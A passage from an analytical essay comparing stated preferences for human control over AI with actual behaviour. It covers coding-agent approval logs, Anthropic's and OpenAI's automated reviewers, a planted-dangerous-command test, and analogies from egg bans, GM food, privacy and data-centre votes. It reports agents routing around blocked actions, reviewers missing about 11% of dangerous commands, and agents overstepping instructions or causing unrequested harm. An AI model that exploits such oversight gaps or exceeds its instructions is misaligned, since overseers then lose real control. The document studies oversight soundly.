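Findings of no difference need larger samples. Kornowicz and Thommes had about 36 people for each method they assigned. A comparison of two groups that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. The average preference for humans over AI in the meta-analyses by Li and colleagues and by Zehnle and colleagues was about a fifth of a standard deviation or less, and the study could easily have missed an effect that small. The result is more believable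 because Himmelstein and Budescu found much the same thing in two studies, but it only supports the conclusion that there is no large effect.

The Milan study has the opposite problem, many trials from few people. Its 392 answers came from 56 participants, and seven answers from one student give less information than one answer from each of seven students. If we treat it as a study of 56 people, the measured correlation is 0.52, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Most of the participants also study computers, and may be more willing than other people to check a computer's output.

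All these experiments with AI were also about advice or help on a task, and participants were free to overrule the system. The researchers didn't ask people whether a human should hold final authority and then give the same people a real chance to surrender it. Until someone does, the correlation of 0.38 from general psychology is a more sensible starting point for a forecast than assuming that what people say about AI predicts nothing. The advice studies give a reason to expect a somewhat lower correlation for what people do once they are using an AI system, but much less reason to expect a lower one for whether they adopt it in the first place.

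The missing study wouldn't be hard to run. A bank could ask its customers who should decide on loans, and later offer those who apply a choice between an immediate automated decision and a slower one by an officer. If the correlation between answers and choices were as strong as 0.38, about 50 applicants would probably be enough to detect it, while a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200. The bank could also vary the officer's delay at random to find out how long people who object to automated decisions will wait for a human one.

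## Records of how people supervise AI agents

Unlike most other uses of AI, coding agents leave a record of how people supervise them, because a log can store the person's answer each time the software asks for permission. Most of these people are working on their own projects. In the logs, programmers approve almost every individual step, object much more often to plans, and hand over more of the checking as they gain experience. In a test with paid coders, most also approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones.

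### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a website. The agent reads some files, edits two of them, runs the tests and uploads the result. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original settings required the programmer to approve every file change and every command.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that programmers using Codex, its coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Programmers can also write standing rules, such as one that allows any command beginning with "python". That rule is broader than it looks, because a Python script can do nearly anything on a computer that the computer's owner can.

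*Auto-approval* lets the agent act without waiting for the user's approval. In Claude Code's bypass mode, the agent goes ahead without a check. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second AI model does the checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go through at once, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. Most other actions go to the checking model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

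Logs can show which button people pressed, which mode they were in, how long the agent worked and whether they stopped it, but not whether anyone read the approval prompt. They also don't capture checking done elsewhere, so a programmer who lets an agent run overnight and reads every changed line in the morning leaves the same approval record as one who never reads the changes.

### What changes with experience

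For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. New users stopped the agent partway through 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.)

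Anthropic interprets the first trend as a steady build-up of trust, but the most experienced users may differ from new users in other ways. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start, while more cautious users may have dropped out or used the agent less. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to what they wanted, as Anthropic acknowledges.

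The same study looked at agents that other businesses build on Claude through its public interface. It sampled nearly a million *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

Claude made these classifications. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a transcript as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

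People were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks can take hundreds of steps, which makes approving each one impractical.

### Less oversight, or a different kind

Anthropic thinks the February figures mostly show people changing how they oversee agents. In its view, experienced users stop approving each action, let the agent work, and step in when something goes wrong. Its main evidence is the rise in interruptions. The figures could also be read as people gradually giving up oversight.

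That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a user who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a request for approval, which doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose an agent asks for approval five times per turn and the user refuses 3% of requests, the average rate that Anthropic later reported. About 14% of turns would then include a refusal, in addition to the 5% with an interruption. If the same user switched to auto-approval and interrupted 9% of turns, they would be stopping the agent about half as often as before. The figure of five requests per turn is invented, but the point holds for any realistic number.

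People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's analysis, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, they had already got enough help.

Better evidence that supervision has changed form comes from outside the company. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. Programmers who object that often are still supervising,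 though the 46% figure relies on an AI model's sorting of the replies, and people who publish their logs may be unusually careful.

Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and presented this as an additional form of oversight. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude asking questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. If they are right, oversight depends more on the user than Anthropic's account suggests.

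Programmers mostly keep the choice of goal for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions. An AI model listed the important decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

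This division of labour works well for faults that users notice, but security holes are easy to miss. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Users also kept more of the agent's output in those sessions than when they shared the writing with it (65% compared with 56%). The code may have suited them better, or they may have looked at it less closely. The extra vulnerabilities make it plausible that users accepted code because it did what they asked, without checking whether it was safe.

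Both readings of the February figures therefore seem partly right. Programmers still set the agent's goal and judge whether the result works. They have largely given up control over individual steps, and a single step can delete a database or publish a password.

### Approving a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

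Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only be asking for a revision. Still, the contrast between commands and plans shows that users readily say no when asked about something they care about and understand. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy.

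To test whether people pay attention when they approve permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

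Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic's published counts are enough to calculate how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
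| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Having a person review everything as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Quinnipiac's respondents may have wanted two readers for medical scans so that each could catch the other's mistakes, but here the human caught almost none of the AI's. (A radiologist looking at one scan is likely to be more attentive than a programmer clicking through dozens of prompts.)

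"Human control" can mean *formal control*, the right to refuse, or *effective control*, the likelihood that a person with that right will stop what ought to be stopped. As far as the testers knew, they had complete formal control, because each command appeared to need their approval. Their effective control was much weaker: they stopped about one in seven of the commands they should have stopped, and about one in twenty late in a session. Pollsters who ask whether a human should approve an AI system's decisions are asking about formal control, so a large majority in favour doesn't show how well the approval would work.

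People can value formal control even when it changes little, as in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. They also may not notice how little they control, like the analysts in Anthropic's trial with experts.

The 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no project to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

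In the survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that reading prompts properly "defeats the point of being faster", because there was something to click every ten seconds.

Approval can fail because of unclear prompts as well as fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had switched on auto-approval in 80 of the cases, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Somebody who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever is inside that script, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt.

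People supervise agents better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of those that went too far.

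This isn't directly comparable with 13.6%, because some of Yan's actions were merely uninvited. Nearly nine in ten of these participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad it offered. The session was also short, and bad requests were common enough to keep people alert. Even so, the gap suggests that effective control depends heavily on how the software asks for permission.

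Another group in the experiment set rules before the day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which is consistent with the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that eight in ten people preferred agents that ask first. But when they were asked about the uninvited actions under those rules, they approved 67% of them. Of the 23 people who had chosen "ask" for private information, 17 let the agent read the private messages.

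No one broke a rule by doing this, since "ask" leaves the decision open, and nothing real was at stake. But this group stopped fewer of the uninvited actions than the group that approved every action one by one, and its members still reported a strong sense of control. What people say about wanting to be asked seems to predict which setting they will pick, but it is a poor guide to how many actions they will stop while using it.

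### A change of default

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users no longer approved every action. Anthropic reports that 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

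These are fairly strong signs of preference, because people had to override the default. It is less clear what they preferred. Before auto mode, the main options were constant interruptions, no checks, or a *sandbox* (a walled-off area that takes effort to set up). Somebody who chose bypass mode had rejected the interruptions, but might have welcomed oversight that took less time. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

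People who use a setting that lets an agent act without asking don't necessarily use it all the time. Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, cites a May 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Someone in that 63% may still have clicked "don't ask again" at some point.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had already set a different default might see a one-time question about switching, and those with a pinned setting kept it. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

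Its competitors also introduced automated reviewers. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, turned one on for all new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that only about 7% of chats in that mode ever interrupt the user. OpenAI made its version optional in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would previously have gone to a person, but went to the reviewer instead, which rejected 7. In 4 of those cases the agent found another way to proceed, which left 3 for a person to handle.

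OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the agent can't reach any more files or networks than before. But the swap does affect who has final authority. Users keep it over most of the agent's work, because they can still stop the agent, change the mode and undo most of what it does, but they don't have it over irreversible actions that the software approves while they are away.

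Claude Code asked users to approve each step by default until August, when the default became an automated check. Keeping a default takes little effort, so the number of people using each default in the logs is probably higher than the number who wanted it. Employers also choose the setting for some users. Garner Health, a health care company, switched on auto mode for all 550 of its employees.

The number of people who switch back would be more informative, because anyone who strongly objects to auto mode and knows about the keyboard shortcut can easily leave it. Answers to the one-time question would be better still, since they require a decision. The best evidence would come from starting new users in one mode or the other at random and checking which mode they use six months later. If most people in both groups were then using auto mode, that would be good evidence that people prefer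 it. If most were still in the mode they started in, that would show that the default largely determines which mode people use.

Anthropic is reporting on its own product and arguing for the change. It commissioned the study of testers and published the results in its announcement of the new default. It also has a commercial interest, because auto mode lets Claude work longer without a person present, and the company advertises that business customers who adopt it submit about 25% more code changes.

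Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the difference doesn't by itself show that auto mode is safer.

The company's engineers were more guarded when they first described auto mode. In their tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and they called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August figures suggest that few people review that carefully. OpenAI and Cursor also report that users stop reading prompts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Perplexity for the same view. All of these companies sell agents,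 but Salerno and colleagues do not, and neither does Yan. In one arm of Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer referred all seven uninvited actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Beyond programmers

Programmers can test an agent's work and usually go back to the previous version if it fails. A person whose agent negotiates a lease or moves money between accounts can do neither. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on its public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so there is much less evidence about other fields.

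Most of the evidence about the general public is self-reported. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) draws on a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. Eleven percent said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, and the same share let it refill shopping carts and pay. Some respondents may have counted ordinary automation, such as a scheduled transfer.

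EY concludes that what people do is shaping the adoption of AI more than what they say, but its evidence for that is thin. Seven in ten respondents agreed that human oversight remains essential, and 16% had used AI that acts alone. Those 16% could all be among the three in ten who didn't agree, in which case nobody acted against their stated view. To find out, EY would have to report how the 16% answered the question about oversight.

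As usual, preferences in the survey varied by task. For redeeming discounts, 36% preferred AI that acts by itself. For investment decisions, 14% did, while 53% wanted an assistant and 33% wanted no AI. EY also found that 24% of people in its "pioneer" markets had used autonomous AI, compared with 11% in "lagging" ones, and suggests that acceptance spreads with experience. But EY used the share of people who had used autonomous AI to decide which markets were pioneers, so some of that gap results from the classification itself.

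Companies that build agents report more caution than one might infer from the coding logs. In an industry survey that Meyers cites, 90% of teams using agents let them write data, 65% only with a human in the loop and 25% with full autonomy. Those answers describe formal control, and the humans may be approving as automatically as Anthropic's testers did. Usage data from Perplexity, which Anthropic's February study mentions, show that people use its agents mostly for productivity and learning, but don't measure how closely they check the work.

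None of these records covers people like the loan applicant, who can't stop the system and can only ask somebody to look again. For parole, credit or welfare, figures on how often people use a right to human review would be more relevant than any record of what programmers do, but few have been published. Low use wouldn't prove that people were satisfied, so it would also help to know how often reviewers change the decision. If they reversed half of the few decisions they reviewed, many people with good grounds for an appeal probably never made one.

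## Purchases compared with votes

A programmer who lets an AI agent run unsupervised can still vote for a law that requires supervision. Economists have studied this kind of split in food markets, where shoppers buy a product every week and then vote to ban it. The laws on eggs and genetically modified food followed people's stated objections rather than their purchases. Something similar may be starting with AI. Most American adults have used it, but in November 2026 nearly every community that held a ballot on data centres, which house its computers, voted against them.

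### The eggs that Californians bought and banned

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which outlawed keeping hens in cages too small for them to turn around in. About 63% voted yes. At the time, only 5% to 10% of the eggs they bought were cage-free, according to Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop*, so a forecast based on purchases would have predicted a heavy defeat. Nationally, specialty eggs had 3.8% of the market in January 2010 (Bovay and Sumner, 2013), and cage-free eggs cost about a dollar, or 56%, more per dozen.

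Later votes had similar results. In 2016 about 78% of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs from tightly caged hens. In 2018 about 63% of Californians approved Proposition 12, which banned both the production and sale of such eggs. Agricultural economists call the mismatch between votes and purchases the *vote-buy gap*. According to Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, one of these economists, Glynn Tonsor, called the 2008 result an "unfunded mandate" because voters demanded costlier farming that shoppers had declined to pay for.

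Most of the yes votes came from people who bought caged eggs, unless turnout differed enormously between them and everyone else. According to WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage free eggs*, 94% of US households buy eggs. Even if every household that bought no eggs (6%) and every household that bought cage-free ones (at most about 10%) voted yes, they would account for only about 16 of the 63 percentage points.

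Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with real food and real money, reported in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Participants chose between snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg snacks. People who had just picked such a snack voted to ban it, so the gap between purchases and votes exists within individuals.

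It is harder to say why the gap exists. Paul and colleagues found some support for the idea that shoppers think they are already buying cage-free eggs, and some for a bandwagon effect in voting. An earlier thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any of the explanations it tested. To the extent that shoppers are mistaken about what they buy, their purchases are bad evidence of what they want, and the vote is the better guide.

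Voters could also be mistaken about the cost. The second Californian vote, in 2018, is a rough test of that. The rules approved in 2008 took effect in 2015, so Californians had been buying eggs under them for more than three years, yet the share voting yes hardly changed. Voters who had backed the first measure only because they didn't expect to pay for it should have reconsidered by then, though few people could say how much of the price of eggs is due to a law.

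The remaining explanation is *free-riding*, leaving others to pay for something that everyone benefits from. Californians eat about 12 billion eggs a year, or 300 each, according to NC State (2022). At an extra dollar per dozen, a person who switches to cage-free eggs pays about $25 more a year. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so that $25 improves the life of one hen. If the same person votes for a ban and it passes, they still pay about $25 more, but around 40 million hens get more space. A person can therefore consistently buy caged eggs and vote to ban them if they think $25 is too much to pay to help one hen but not to help 40 million.

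That reasoning is sound, but it probably explains only part of the gap. The gap also appeared in a laboratory, where a vote affected a few snacks rather than 40 million hens. Some people may see the vote as a question about how farmers should treat hens, and the purchase as a question about which carton to buy.

The bans have lasted, and the US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey that has since asked residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much money they would need to save before they would vote to lift the ban. The survey is better designed than most polls on AI because its question includes both the vote and the price. A comparable poll on AI would ask people how much cheaper a loan would have to be before they would vote to abolish the right to a human decision.

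### Genetically modified food

European surveys once found 80% to 90% opposition to genetically modified (GM) products, according to Times Higher Education's *Are European consumers really bothered about GM foods?* Ruffieux reports in *Consumers behaviours when confronted with GMOs in food* that 89% of people in France opposed GM organisms in their food.

To see whether shoppers would act on this, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004), in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, asked a demographically representative sample of French consumers to bid on foods that differed only in GM content. In this type of auction, participants name the most they would pay, but their own bid can't influence the price they pay, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

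| Response to GM content | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Wouldn't buy at any price | 35% |
| Would buy if it was cheap enough | 42% |
| Didn't mind, or preferred it | 23% |

Noussair and colleagues contrast these results with the surveys, since 65% of participants would buy GM food at some price. But the 42% who wanted a discount also thought GM content made the food worse. Together with the 35% who refused to buy it at any price, they make up 77% of participants, close to the level of opposition in the surveys. The surveys measured roughly how many people disliked GM food, but not how much they disliked it. Polls on AI probably have the same weakness. A respondent who says that a human should make the final decision on a loan could refuse to let AI decide on any terms, or could accept it for a slightly lower interest rate.

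In this case the opposition largely won. In the late 1990s many European supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand products. The EU later required GM food to be approved before sale and labelled, with an exception to the labelling rule for accidental traces of up to 0.9%. Even if only a third of shoppers, rather than 89%, won't buy a biscuit with GM ingredients, a supermarket has good reason to drop the GM version if it saves only a little on ingredients. The other two thirds then can't buy it either.

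A Swiss study comes closest to comparing votes and purchases by the same people. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops. Researchers later sold bread labelled as made with organic, conventional or GM corn at five locations, and asked buyers in a questionnaire how they had voted. People who walked past the stall got no questionnaire, so the strongest objectors may be missing. Purchases depended on the circumstances of the sale in ways that political attitudes didn't explain, and putting GM bread on the stall even raised total sales. The bread sales didn't predict what would happen to the law, as Parliament has extended the ban several times.

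### Personal data for a pizza

In 2014 a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered every undergraduate some Bitcoin, a digital currency. Students had to choose a digital wallet to keep it in, and the wallets differed in how well they protected privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) compared what the students said about privacy with what they did. According to the blog post *A Free Pizza in Exchange for Your Friend's Privacy* (shiwani42, 2026), the project involved 3,108 students, with $100 in Bitcoin each.

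The researchers found that students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up information about their friends in return for a pizza. Small differences in the effort of choosing a wallet affected how private a wallet they picked, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made them less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever they had said they wanted. Susan Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally don't seem willing to take "even very small actions" to preserve their privacy.

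The second and third findings also undermine the wallet choice as a measure of what the students wanted, so it doesn't show that they didn't care about privacy. The effort depended partly on the random order in which the screen listed the wallets, which had nothing to do with how much privacy a student wanted. The version published this year is titled *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), and "choice architecture" refers to the layout of options. As with the default settings of coding agents, the students' choices were real but partly reflected how somebody had arranged the screen. The pizza is also flawed as evidence, because the students who ate it gave up their friends' privacy more than their own.

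Law and the market later moved closer to what people said they wanted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and in 2020 about 56% of Californian voters approved a measure that strengthened the state's privacy law. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people who saw the question said no. Refusing took one tap, about as much effort as agreeing. This suggests many people want privacy but will make almost no effort to get it, so how much they get depends on who writes the rules and designs the screens.

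### Collective traps

The egg and data examples show that people don't always buy what they would vote for. Competition can even push everyone into acting in ways that none of them wants, which is a *collective trap*.

Suppose Ann and Ben are tax advisers in the same town. Each can either read every return that an AI system prepares or let the system file returns unread. If both do the same, each makes a profit of $100,000 a year. If only one stops reading, that adviser can charge less and takes $50,000 of profit from the other. Being able to vouch for the returns they file is worth $30,000 a year to each of them, so the table adds that amount to the profit of an adviser who reads the returns. Each cell shows Ann's result first and Ben's second, in thousands of dollars.

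| | Ben reads the returns | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reads the returns** | 130, 130 | 80, 150 |
| **Ann delegates** | 150, 80 | 100, 100 |

If Ben reads his returns, Ann gets 150 by delegating hers and 130 by reading them. If Ben delegates, she gets 100 by delegating and 80 by reading. She does better by delegating either way, and so does Ben, so both delegate and get 100 each. Both would prefer that neither delegated, since each would then get 130.

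Suppose each adviser values reading the returns at *v* thousand dollars. Ann delegates whenever *v* is below 50 because, whatever Ben does, delegating either earns her an extra 50 or saves her from losing 50. But if *v* is above zero, both advisers would prefer that everyone read the returns. A usage log that shows both of them delegating therefore shows only that *v* is below 50. They might be glad to stop reading returns (*v* below zero), or they might delegate only because of competition (*v* between 0 and 50). A vote on requiring a human reader for every return would distinguish the two cases, because the advisers would support the rule only in the second.

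Clients of tax advisers might vote the other way if delegation makes the advice cheaper. Similarly, two competing bakers would prefer that neither cut prices, but their customers wouldn't welcome an agreement to keep prices up. A vote can also end a trap among competitors only if the same law binds all of them.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trap in social media. Researchers usually measure what a product is worth to people by asking how much money they would want in exchange for giving it up while everyone else keeps using it. That method misses any harm the product does to people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that someone who leaves a popular platform may face social exclusion, so part of the money people ask for is compensation for being left out.

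Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram in which the answers had real consequences. The students benefited from both platforms by the usual measure, but the benefit became a loss once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. On average, the students would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The researchers also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist, even though their screen time would have suggested that they liked it.

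The same method would work for AI. Researchers could ask a company's staff how much they would need to be paid to give up their AI agent for a month while their colleagues kept theirs, and how much if the whole office gave them up. If the second sum were much lower, or negative, part of their use would be an effort to keep up with colleagues. The Rutgers survey gives some reason to expect this at work, since nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. It is less likely for private errands, because a person who lets an agent book a holiday doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage.

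### AI in the elections of November 2026

Votes are also conduct, and in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in 41 local contests decided on measures about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures in favour of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. Six local votes earlier in the year had also favoured limits.

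The places that voted aren't a random sample, since bans tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But the 13 measures in favour of development also lost. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

How much AI affected the choice of candidates is less clear, partly because pollsters asked about it in different ways. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, 1% of respondents named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of respondents in an October NBC poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres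 a crucial or major factor. These results do not necessarily conflict, because respondents to the first two polls had to pick one issue, while those in the exit poll could rate AI as important alongside others.

Analysts disagree about whether concern about AI changed who won the midterms. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* says Democrats won at least partly by using voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

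Hashim's reading fits the evidence better. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this could be because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

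Other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that, in an early count, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats had records that favoured AI. That is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two campaign groups critical of the AI industry lost, but it was a very bad year for Republicans generally, and campaign groups tend to pick opponents they can beat.

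So opposition to data centres was decisive when they were the only question on the ballot, but mattered much less when voters had to weigh them against everything else a candidate stood for. A rule about who decides on loans or parole will usually reach voters in the second way, as one item in a party's programme. If so, the law could go for years without requiring human control even though most people polled want it, unless someone puts the question to a separate vote or politicians fear that someone will.

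The ballots also concerned buildings, and some objections to the buildings had nothing to do with who makes decisions. Voters worried about electricity bills and water, and Mills reports that some told Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, that the sites were "soulless". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a broader complaint from voters, that the world was "less and less in their control". This complaint is closer to the subject of the polls on final decisions, but it is one adviser's impression.

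Still, AI now has a version of the vote-buy gap. In a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and in the Rutgers survey that summer, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool. If both figures are right, at least 42% of adults have used AI and oppose a data centre near their home. Many of them may accept data centres in other towns. That would be free-riding in the opposite direction from the eggs, because if every town refused, people would lose a service that many of them want to keep.

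## Acceptance before and after introduction

People who tell pollsters that AI shouldn't decide on loans or parole might change their minds after living under a system that does. Support for Stockholm's charge on driving into the city rose by 19 percentage points within months of its introduction. But experience with nuclear power has not persuaded people in several countries to support it, and driverless taxis have so far gained support from their passengers but from few other people.

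### Stockholm's congestion charge

A *congestion charge* is a fee for driving in a crowded area at busy times. Economists had recommended one for Stockholm for decades without persuading the public. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, describes how the city adopted one anyway. Before the 2002 election, the Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. Her party then needed the small Green party's support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of the charge in return. Opponents, confident of winning, called for a referendum, and the politicians scheduled it for after the trial.

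The trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and queuing times fell by 30% to 50%. The trial ended on 31 July and the referendum took place in September, so voters had recently driven both with and without the charge.

| Time | Support for the charge |
|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% |
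| Just before the trial | 34% |
| During the trial | 53% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge became permanent | 65% |
| Late 2013 | 72% |

The polls asked people how they would vote on the charge, so the question matched the later behaviour very closely, as the compatibility principle recommends. Answers given just before the trial still differed from the result by 19 points, while those given during the trial matched it. The earlier respondents may well have reported their views accurately, but they had not yet experienced the charge.

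Self-interest explains only part of the change. Among car owners who often paid the charge, support rose from a low of 15% to 53% by 2011. Support also fell before the trial and rose afterwards among people who didn't own a car. Eliasson thinks politics helped too. The referendum gave the charge legitimacy, and the new government set aside the revenue for a road tunnel, which made the charge look less like an attack on drivers.

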